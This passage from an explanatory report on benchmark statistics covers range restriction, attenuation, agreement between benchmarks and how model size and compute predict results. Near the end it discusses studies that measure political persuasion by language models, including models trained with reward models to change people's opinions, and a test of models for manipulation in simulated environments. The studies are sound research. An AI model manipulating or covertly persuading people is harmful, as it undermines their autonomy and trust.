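Selection can also change which of two traits looks more important. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, one trait correlates with the outcome at 0.50 and a second at 0.45. If the sample includes only the top 30 percent on the first trait, the correlations fall to 0.29 for the first and 0.33 for the second, because selection narrows the spread of the first trait more than that of the second. A researcher who picks models with similar training computation could conclude for this reason alone that data quality matters more than computation.

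A narrow spread of scores can even reverse a correlation's sign. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, retell a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Corps let 1,036 soldiers into pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. In the full group, every test correlated positively with success in training. Among the soldiers who would have met the standards used at the end of the war, one test correlated negatively. This can happen when admission depends on several tests together. A candidate who does badly on one test gets in only by doing well on the others, so in the selected group, low scores on that test can go along with better flying. Similarly, a small model on a list of the most capable systems is probably very good for its size, so size may look unimportant within that list.

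### How chance limits a correlation

The 6 points of other variation in the first example include both real causes, such as data quality, and chance. Reliability measures how much of the observed variation is real:

reliability = 1 − variance of the noise / variance of the observed scores

Suppose each model answers 200 questions and has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right. Chance alone gives its score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points, so its error variance is 4.5. If the models' observed scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100 and the reliability is 1 − 4.5/100 = 0.955. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the variance is 9 and the reliability is 0.5. The test is equally precise in both cases, but chance produces half the variance in the second.

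Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation, an effect called attenuation. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the real values, then on average

observed correlation = real correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Even a perfect real correlation therefore has a limited observed value.

| Observed spread | Reliability | Limit with a perfectly measured trait | Limit with an equally reliable test |
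|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 points | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If the real correlation between two such tests is 0.8, a researcher will typically see 0.76 with the wider spread and 0.40 with the narrower one, though the correlation in a small sample may exceed the limit by chance. The order of the models also becomes less reliable. Two models whose real success rates are about 90 percent and differ by 2 points will come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

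Using 800 questions instead of 200 reduces the noise variance from 4.5 to about 1.1 and raises the reliability of the narrow group's scores from 0.5 to 0.8. The noise may be even smaller if all the models answer the same questions.

Noise in measuring the trait can also flatten the slope, whereas selection on the trait alone does not. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) points out that selection doesn't change the slope if it is directly on the measured trait, or if the trait is measured without error. A model's number of parameters is usually precise, so a study can compare slopes across narrow and wide groups of sizes. If the trait is another benchmark score and the models happen to be similar in ability, the measured slope is the real slope multiplied by that benchmark's reliability in that group. In the example above, a real slope of 10 would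 appear as 9.6 in the wide group and as 5 in the narrow one.

### Four causes of a narrow spread

The simplest cause of a narrow spread is that the models in the study are alike. A researcher may compare five companies' newest flagship models, or only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The wider population of models still varies. If the researcher chose the models by the trait being studied, the Case 2 formula describes how the correlation changes.

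Ceiling and floor effects narrow the spread of scores even among very different models. As scores approach the maximum, the real differences between them shrink faster than chance errors do. In the success-rate formula used earlier to compare gaps, a small difference in ability changes the success rate *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that difference. This factor falls from 0.25 at a 50 percent success rate to 0.02 at 98 percent, so real differences become about 13 times smaller. The standard error depends on the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), so it becomes only 3.6 times smaller, falling from 3.5 points to 1.0 on a 200-question test. Adding questions of the same difficulty would reduce the noise, but adding harder ones would also make the real differences larger again.

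Coarse scoring can hide differences at any level of difficulty. If a judge gives whole marks from 1 to 5, answers that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4. Rounding can also exaggerate a small difference, since answers that deserve 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4. Rounding matters little when the models' scores range from 1 to 5, but if all the models deserve between 3.6 and 4.4, they all get the same mark and the correlation can't be calculated.

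Finally, the models may have converged in ability. If every developer adopts a training method that lets small models do a task as well as large ones, scores will be close together even on a precise test with plenty of room at both ends. The slope then falls along with the correlation, and the weak correlation correctly describes the models. Models can also converge in the trait being compared with the scores. If all current models use about the same amount of training computation, a narrow sample represents them accurately, and a wider range would describe earlier models.

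These causes can occur together. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the spread of the trait, the slope and the reliability of the scores as well as the correlation coefficient.

### Correcting for a narrow range

A researcher who knows *u* can turn the formula around to estimate the full-range correlation. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard version, in which *K* = 1/*u* is the full standard deviation of the trait divided by the restricted one:

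*R* = *rK* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*K*²)

With *r* = 0.32 and *K* = 4, the formula recovers the original 0.8. The result depends heavily on *u*. An observed correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.35 if *u* is 0.9, 0.56 if *u* is 0.5 and 0.80 if *u* is 0.25.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.32 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79. Correcting both ends for *u* = 0.25 widens the interval to −0.86 to 0.98. The corrected estimate is 0.8, but the data are compatible with almost any relationship, including a strong negative one.

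Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it, and few AI studies have even 100 models. In Dunbar and Linn's example of 100 people and a corrected correlation of 0.5, correction raises the standard error from 0.092 to 0.135 if the full standard deviation is twice the restricted one. Restoring the lost precision would then take about 117 more people, or 328 if the full standard deviation is three times the restricted one.

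The correction can also be wrong on average if its conditions fail. It tends to underestimate the correlation when the line is flatter at the extremes than in the middle, and to overestimate it when the scatter is narrower at the extremes. Both patterns can occur near a benchmark's ceiling. Dunbar and Linn report that in simulations that combined them, the flatter line usually had the larger effect, so the corrected correlation was still too low.

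A researcher who doesn't know what determined the selection will usually correct too little. When Dunbar and Linn selected on the third variable but treated the trait as the basis of selection, the correction raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.54 instead of 0.60. With data on the third variable, a different formula raised it to 0.59. A method called Case IV is meant for cases where that variable is unknown, but *Revisiting Case IV* criticizes it for relying on an assumption that researchers cannot test, that the unknown variable is related to the outcome only through the trait.

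Despite these problems, correction has worked fairly well with large samples. Carretta and Ree cite a study of 147,288 US Navy test results in which researchers imposed different degrees of selection and compared the corrected correlations with the known full-range ones. Every corrected correlation was closer to the full-range value than the uncorrected one was, though the corrections were less accurate when selection was extreme.

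Choosing the full range is a harder problem for AI research. Carretta and Ree give the example of a law school that wants to know how well an admission test predicts grades. If the school corrects to the national spread of test scores, it will probably overestimate the correlation, because it should use the spread among its own applicants. For AI models, the population might be every model ever released or only the ones a company would consider buying. These populations have different spreads, so *R* has no single correct value.

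### The dispute over hiring tests

Psychologists who study hiring tests want to know how well a test predicts job performance among applicants, but they have performance ratings only for the people an employer hired. They have argued for decades about how much to correct for the narrower spread of scores in that group. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that their field, including their own earlier work, has corrected far too much.

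They argue that the size of the correction should depend on how the employees in each study were hired. If a company uses only the test and hires the top half of its applicants, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is about 60 percent of the applicants', so a large correction is appropriate. But in most studies, researchers tested current employees who had been hired in some other way, such as by interview. If interview results correlate with test scores at 0.5 and the company hires the top 30 percent by interview, the standard deviation of test scores among those hired is still about 90 percent of the applicants', so the correction should be small.

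Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, often took *u* from the few studies that had data on applicants and applied it to the rest. One European analysis of cognitive ability tests found 120 studies but could estimate *u* for only 20, and about 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. The average observed correlation with job performance was 0.29. Correcting for the unreliability of performance ratings raised it to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues accept only the correction for unreliability. Combining several such analyses, they estimate the correlation for cognitive ability at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in a widely cited 1998 summary. They estimate that structured interviews predict performance best, at 0.42.

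Oh and colleagues call the recommendation too sweeping. They argue that a lack of data on applicants does not mean there was no selection, and that typical values of *u* range from the 0.70s for cognitive tests to the 0.90s for personality tests. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national figures, adjusted downward because applicants for one job differ less from one another than people across the whole workforce do. They also cite research that found similar correlations in studies of applicants and of current employees, which suggests similar restriction in both.

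In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues argue that the research on similar correlations, read in full, supports their side. That research found average correlations of 0.34 in studies of current employees, 0.30 in studies of applicants where the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 where the employer used it to hire. They also say they favor correction whenever the necessary information exists.

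The reply also revisits the large body of US government studies behind the 0.51 figure. The original analysis put *u* at 0.67. A reanalysis got 0.77, and adjusting for the smaller spread among applicants for a single job raises this to 0.86. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 gives 0.36 if *u* is 0.67, but 0.29 if *u* is 0.86. A second set of government studies, with about 38,000 people, showed almost no range restriction.

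Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further than either side and considers the whole practice of using corrected figures in hiring dubious.

Sackett and colleagues make a strong case against borrowing *u* from studies with a different kind of selection, and the later government data support them. But their default of leaving a correlation uncorrected gives the same result as assuming that *u* is 1, which is also a guess when nobody knows the applicants' spread. They accept this because they expect the underestimate to be small. It may be larger in AI studies, where researchers often choose models for being large, recent or highly ranked, and the trait of interest may be closely related to those qualities. A borrowed value of *u* would be no safer there, and with ten or twenty models, the uncertainty from chance may be larger than the correction.

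### When the sample is unusually wide

A sample can also vary more than the population of interest, which raises the correlation. The Case 2 formula still applies, with *u* above 1. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.76 if the sample's spread is twice the population's, and 0.87 if it is three times the population's.

Correlations are often inflated when researchers compare extreme groups and leave out the middle, because the sample is then more spread out than the population. Carretta and Ree describe an invented student who keeps only the fifth of employees with the highest scores on a personality trait and the fifth with the lowest. The student finds a correlation of 0.53, which correction reduces to 0.27. Those figures imply that the sample is more than twice as spread out as the population. But if the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, keeping the top and bottom fifths would make the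 spread about one and a half times as wide and raise a correlation of 0.27 to about 0.38.

Studies of AI models can get a very wide range of scores by including old or tiny models, as Zhang and colleagues did in their full set of 61.

A wide sample can produce a strong correlation even when there is none within any group of similar models. Suppose five old models average 30 percent on two benchmarks and five new ones average 70 percent on both. Within each group, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. Each group's average is 20 points from the overall average, which contributes a variance of 20² = 400 to each benchmark, and the differences within the groups contribute 5² = 25. The correlation across all ten models is 400/425 = 0.94, but someone choosing among the five new models could not use their order on one benchmark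 to predict their order on the other.

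## How does the choice of models and tests change agreement between benchmarks?

Benchmarks usually agree about models that are far apart in ability and often disagree about models that are close together. Measured agreement therefore depends on which models a study includes, as well as which benchmarks it compares.

Researchers often validate a new benchmark by correlating its results with those of an established one. They can cite high agreement as evidence that the new benchmark measures the same thing, or that a shortened version can replace the original, and low agreement as evidence that the benchmark measures something new. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) examined how much agreement depends on the researcher's choices, using more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models, with scores up to January 2024.

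Agreement depended heavily on the choice of comparison benchmark. The Open LLM Leaderboard combines several academic tests. Across 20 randomly chosen models, its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.81 with MMLU but only 0.36 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Someone validating a similar benchmark could make it look good by comparing it with MMLU, or bad by comparing it with Chatbot Arena.

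### Many models or a few neighbors

A correlation calculated from only a few models depends heavily on which models are chosen. When Perlitz and colleagues drew small random sets of models, the standard deviation of tau across sets approached 0.25. Tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared.

Two unrelated benchmarks can appear to agree by chance, especially when they rank only a few models. Tau between unrelated rankings averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.41 for five models, 0.25 for ten and 0.16 for twenty. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with four other benchmarks. Tau was 0.60 with LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena), 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with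 BrowseComp. Two random orderings of five models would reach 0.60 or more about 12 percent of the time, so the paper is right to treat its figures as descriptive.

Perlitz and colleagues tested the effect of range by comparing random sets of models with sets of neighbors in the ranking, such as the models in places 3 to 7. Benchmarks agreed less about the neighbors than about random sets of the same size, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. Because set size was equal, the lower agreement must come from how similar the neighbors were.

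Agreement also varied with the models' place in the ranking. The last column gives the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, calculated from tau.

| Models compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked | Just below 0.5 | Almost 75% |
| Middle | Below 0.2 | Less than 60% |
| Top | Around 0.3 | About 65% |

The lowest-ranked models had a much wider spread of scores than the rest, which fits the higher agreement between benchmarks on those models. Spread doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, and Perlitz and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the difference between the middle-ranked and top-ranked models.

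They recommend four practices:

1. Compare a new benchmark with a combination of all suitable benchmarks, using each model's average win rate, instead of with one or two.
2. Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range.
3. Judge the correlation against those that other benchmarks achieve with the same reference, and accept it if it is no more than one standard deviation below their average.
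4. Report agreement at several levels of detail, such as among 5, 10 and 20 neighboring models.

The third practice replaces fixed thresholds such as 0.7 or 0.8, which some researchers apply to any kind of correlation, with a relative one. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, the Pearson correlation was roughly 0.86 times tau plus 0.21. Two benchmarks with a tau of 0.60 would therefore have a Pearson correlation of about 0.73, so they would pass a threshold of 0.7 on Pearson but fail it on tau. However, if the correlations follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of benchmarks will pass the relative threshold, even if all of them agree poorly with the reference.

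Using the first three practices together reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. But selecting models at random from the whole range keeps the range wide, so these more consistent results describe agreement about a broad mix of models. Only the fourth practice tests whether benchmarks agree about close competitors, and Perlitz and colleagues note that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three.

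### Epoch AI's median of 0.73

Epoch AI publishes correlations between the benchmarks in its database, which includes much newer models. The median Spearman correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.54, so two benchmarks would typically put 77 percent of model pairs in the same order.

Epoch AI's account of the analysis is inconsistent. It reports 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its description of the method. In the summary, the median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but the method description reverses these figures. The summary's correlations are more likely to be right, because Epoch AI also writes that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

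Every pair of benchmarks in the analysis shares at least five models, which is a low minimum. With only five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.98. The median of many such correlations is more reliable than any one of them, but taking the median does not correct a bias that affects most pairs.

Epoch AI warns of one such bias, which comes from models' release dates. Newer models generally have more training computation and more ability, so benchmarks that cover many years of models will rank them similarly. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it has fewer easy comparisons. A lower correlation for Fiction.liveBench would therefore not show that it measures a more unusual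 ability.

The median of 0.73 therefore depends on both the benchmarks and the models that people happened to run on them. Epoch AI does not report how the median changes when every benchmark covers the same short period, which someone choosing among current models would need to know.

### A correlation that changes sign

Choosing different models can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analyzed the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. Two of these are MATH, which consists of competition mathematics, and MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story. Across all the models, scores on MATH and MuSR had a Spearman correlation of about 0.50. Among 188 models with published scores for each part of the benchmarks, the correlation was −0.635.

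A difference in size range could in principle cause such a reversal. Suppose models better at mathematics are worse at MuSR than other models of the same size, but larger models are better at both. Scores on the two tests would then correlate positively across a wide range of sizes and negatively across a narrow one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Sha and Zhao use the term for their result.

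A partial correlation, which estimates the relationship between two scores among models of equal size, can test this explanation.

| Models | Correlation | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | About +0.50 | +0.32 |
| 188 selected models | −0.635 | −0.625 |

Holding model size constant lowers the correlation in the full leaderboard from 0.50 to 0.32, but does not make it negative as it is in the smaller group, so size is not the main cause of the difference between the two groups. Their correlations differ by 1.14 before the adjustment and 0.95 after it, so size accounts for about a sixth of the difference. The rest comes from which models of a given size are in the smaller group. This split is rough, because correlations are not additive and the figure of 0.32 covers only the 3,502 models whose size Sha and Zhao could determine.

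Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to differences in model size, but acknowledge that size cannot explain the negative correlation within the 188 models. They suggest that selection or training style may be responsible. Another of their checks favors selection. When they divided the full leaderboard into seven overlapping groups, some by model family and some by size, MATH and MuSR correlated positively in every group.

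The 188 models include too many well-known ones and too few obscure ones. Some might be well known for mathematics and others for reasoning about text, so the two abilities could be negatively correlated in this group even if they rise together in models generally. Some developers may also have trained so heavily for mathematics that their models got worse at other tasks. Separating these explanations would require knowing how each model was trained and why it is in the group. The confidence interval, from −0.71 to −0.54, may also be too narrow because it treats the models as independent, when many models on public leaderboards are variants of one another.

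For some other pairs of benchmarks, the range of model sizes did hide disagreement. Among the 188 models, GPQA and MATH correlated at −0.34, and at −0.58 with size held constant. In contrast, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96 on the full leaderboard and at least 0.88 in each of the seven groups. The range-restriction formula predicts that a correlation this strong will fall less than a weaker one when the spread narrows. Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.96 to 0.86, but lowers one of 0.50 to 0.28.

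Two rankings can agree on almost every pair of models and still have different winners. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the overall score, about 97 percent of model pairs kept their order (a tau of 0.946 between the old and new rankings). Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth place.

### When the best models score alike

Agreement on the ranking of the best models also falls when a benchmark is too easy for them. In *EconEvals* (2025), which tests economic decisions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored nearly perfectly at the basic level, while the hard level separated them. Their ranking at the basic level would be a very poor predictor of their order on another test, although that level can still separate them from much weaker models.

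*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. It calls a benchmark stagnant if the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, because a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again.

Their saturation index compares the best model's score with the fifth-best model's. With *s*₁ and *s*₅ as the two scores, written as fractions, and *n* as the number of questions,

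standard error = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*)

index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The usual standard error formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results.

By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions as the sample size. Suppose the best model scores 96 percent on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 92 percent. With the square root, the standard error of the gap is 7.1 points and the index is 0.73, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 500 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points, the four-point gap is statistically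 significant, and the index is below 0.001.

When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, of five, though most moved only to a neighboring category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Their data can therefore show which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but not that about half have stopped distinguishing the best models.

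Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, although the formula partly guarantees this because more questions reduce the standard error. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

Saturation also changes which models researchers can compare. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a mathematics test. Developers may omit a benchmark for other reasons, such as cost. A correlation calculated from reported scores on MMLU and a newer benchmark will leave out many of the strongest models, so it cannot show how well the two benchmarks agree on those models.

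### The upper limit of METR's tasks

A similar problem affects METR's time horizons, even though they have no maximum score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50 percent. To place that point accurately, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails as well as tasks it completes.

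In March 2026, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. This wide range makes it easy to distinguish a 2019 model from a 2025 one. But the strongest models nearly always complete the shortest tasks, so their results depend mostly on the few long ones.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

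The shape of the curve adds uncertainty. METR found that reasonable alternative shapes would lower recent models' time horizons at a 50 percent success rate by up to 35 percent and raise those at an 80 percent success rate by up to 100 percent.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. For example, if the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, all the strong models benefit. Still, METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, sees little point in asking whether a new model is just below the previous best or 10 or 20 percent above it. If another benchmark ranked two such models in the opposite order, that would be only weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

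### Noise or real specialization

When benchmarks disagree about top models, the scores may be noisy, the models may have different strengths, or both. Noise alone can make a benchmark disagree with a shorter version of itself. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) used hundreds of models to compare full benchmarks with small selections of their questions. The short and full versions agreed more often about pairs of models whose scores were further apart. Because both versions draw on the same questions, specialization in different subjects is less likely to explain their disagreements about close pairs.

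Knowing how reliable the scores are helps separate noise from specialization. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.3 among the top models. If each has a reliability of 0.5 in that group, the correlation without noise would be 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6, and much of the disagreement is noise. If each has a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation is only 0.32, and the models must have different strengths. Perlitz and colleagues did not measure reliability, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the low agreement they found among the top models. They argue that future comparisons should include reliability.

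Differences on individual questions can also reflect chance as well as real differences between models. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of models with more than 60 percent accuracy gave different answers to 16 to 38 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro. The paper attributes this to systematic differences in how the models represent and reason about information. But two models that each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, with unrelated errors, would differ on at least 32 percent even if neither had special strengths. Researchers would have to run each model several times to find out how much of the difference is systematic. Liu and Han did this for coding tasks and found that switching models flipped twice as many outcomes as rerunning the same model, so chance and real differences both contributed.

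Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides some direct evidence that models specialize. In its principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, one general component captured about half the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that do well on computer-use and other agent tasks from models that do well on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, so the component is less likely to be due to chance. However, many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have exaggerated the patterns those models share.

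Sha and Zhao's data also suggest that the strongest models differ from each other in more ways than fairly strong models do. They measured how many independent directions the scores vary in, which they call effective dimensionality. For two benchmarks with equal variance and a correlation of *r*, it is 2/(1 + *r*²), which is 2 when the scores are uncorrelated and 1 when they correlate perfectly. For the leaderboard's six benchmarks, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao think the strongest models differ more because their developers emphasize different things, such as reasoning or following instructions. Noise could also contribute, since it makes up a larger share of the variance when models have similar scores.

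This pattern differs from Perlitz and colleagues' finding that agreement was lowest in the middle of the ranking. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, and Sha and Zhao examined models in groups of 500, so neither pattern is likely to hold for every leaderboard.

Distinguishing noise from specialization is especially important for safety tests, because a low correlation can lead researchers to conclude that a trait does not exist. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a study that tested six models for manipulation in six simulated environments. The average Spearman correlation between the environments' rankings of the models was 0.055, and the researchers concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. The result is evidence against a strong tendency that appears in every environment and differs greatly between models. But the rankings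 would also look unrelated if the models had stable tendencies that were similar, or if each environment measured those tendencies imprecisely.

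## Do size, compute and general capability predict results, and do such findings replicate?

Larger models and models trained with more compute do better on average on most tests. How well size or compute predicts a particular result depends on the scoring, the range of models and how researchers prompt them, so a second study can easily get a different answer.

### From probabilities to right answers

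Multiple-choice scoring can hide much of the effect of training computation. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the models' training computation with their scores on that question, and they repeated this at each stage of the scoring:

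1. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
2. Exponentiating the log-likelihood gives the probability itself.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. Accuracy is 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. An alternative, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between the shares and a perfect answer, so lower is better.

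Here is an invented question with four options.

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 20% |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 30%, 5%, 5% |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 33% |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is ten times as likely as the smaller one to write the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of one of the wrong options rose even more.

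On ARC Challenge, compute and log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Exponentiating the log-likelihood keeps the models in the same order, so it cannot change a rank correlation. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarizing the correlations, the scoring stages ranked in this order 82 percent of the time with Pearson correlations, 86 percent with Spearman and 90 percent with Kendall.

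These correlations are for single questions, where the outcome is only right or wrong. A benchmark score averages many questions and can follow compute much more closely, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging does not fully solve the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the model gets a question right, and these changes need not cancel out. To predict accuracy, researchers would also need to predict how the wrong options gain probability.

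### Size and single political messages

Persuasion has no answer key. Researchers measure it by how far people's opinions move, so every model's score needs many participants.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, used 24 models to write 720 short messages on ten US policy issues. They then asked 25,982 American adults for their opinions. Some had read a message from a model, others one by a human researcher, and a control group had read none. The researchers gave the open-weight base models the same fine-tuning so differences in later training would not obscure the effect of size.

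A model of average size in the study, with about 38 billion parameters, moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points. At that rate, doubling a model's size would add 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase would add 2.9 points, whether from 7 to 70 billion parameters or from 70 to 700 billion.

The largest models did not clearly show even that much benefit. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. The sizes of the first two are secret, but if they have 300 billion parameters, as the study cautiously assumes, the fitted line would put them 4.7 points ahead of Qwen1.5-7B. Either the benefit of size flattens out faster than the line predicts, or Qwen1.5-7B did unusually well for its size. A test for the extra curvature that faster flattening would produce found none.

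To explain the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for task completion, which meant whether they were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Both commercial models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected larger models to make single messages little more persuasive.

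However, a perfect score here shows that a model has reached the ceiling on task completion, not on persuasion. The measure only checks whether an argument is coherent and on topic, so it cannot distinguish a good argument from a brilliant one. It explains well why the smallest models failed, but it is little help in predicting how persuasive a model larger than GPT-4 could be.

### Size and conversations

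A much larger study the following year, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), moved from single messages to conversations. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message.

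The study estimated the effect of training compute separately for models given the same conversational training and for models that their developers had trained with their own methods.

| Models | Extra persuasion per tenfold increase in computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical conversation training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

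Differences in post-training could outweigh large differences in compute. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o probably had the same pre-training, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. That is slightly more than the gain associated with a hundredfold increase in compute on the trend line for all models. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, which probably used much more compute.

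Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning on 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which was not significant. A second method used a reward model trained to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This method added 2.3 points for two open-weight Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models with their developers' own training gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

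Prompting made a difference of similar size. A model told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a technique built on listening) did worse than the basic prompt. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points.

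### A plateau, a ceiling or too few models?

Among models with their developers' own training, compute had only a weak effect on persuasion. Persuasion could have stopped improving with scale, but the weak effect could also come from the range of models, a limit on how far opinions can move, or differences in how the models were trained.

Estimated training computation varied about 360-fold among these models, compared with about 5,000-fold among the models with identical conversation training. Their slope was also 1.41 points lower, a statistically significant difference. The narrower range alone is unlikely to explain this, because a narrower range of computation does not flatten the slope on average.

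Two other explanations fit better. First, developers' later training varied, and some of the best may have gone into models other than the largest. Second, the compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, and errors in measuring a trait flatten its estimated slope. There could still be a real plateau, but the study cannot separate it from these effects.

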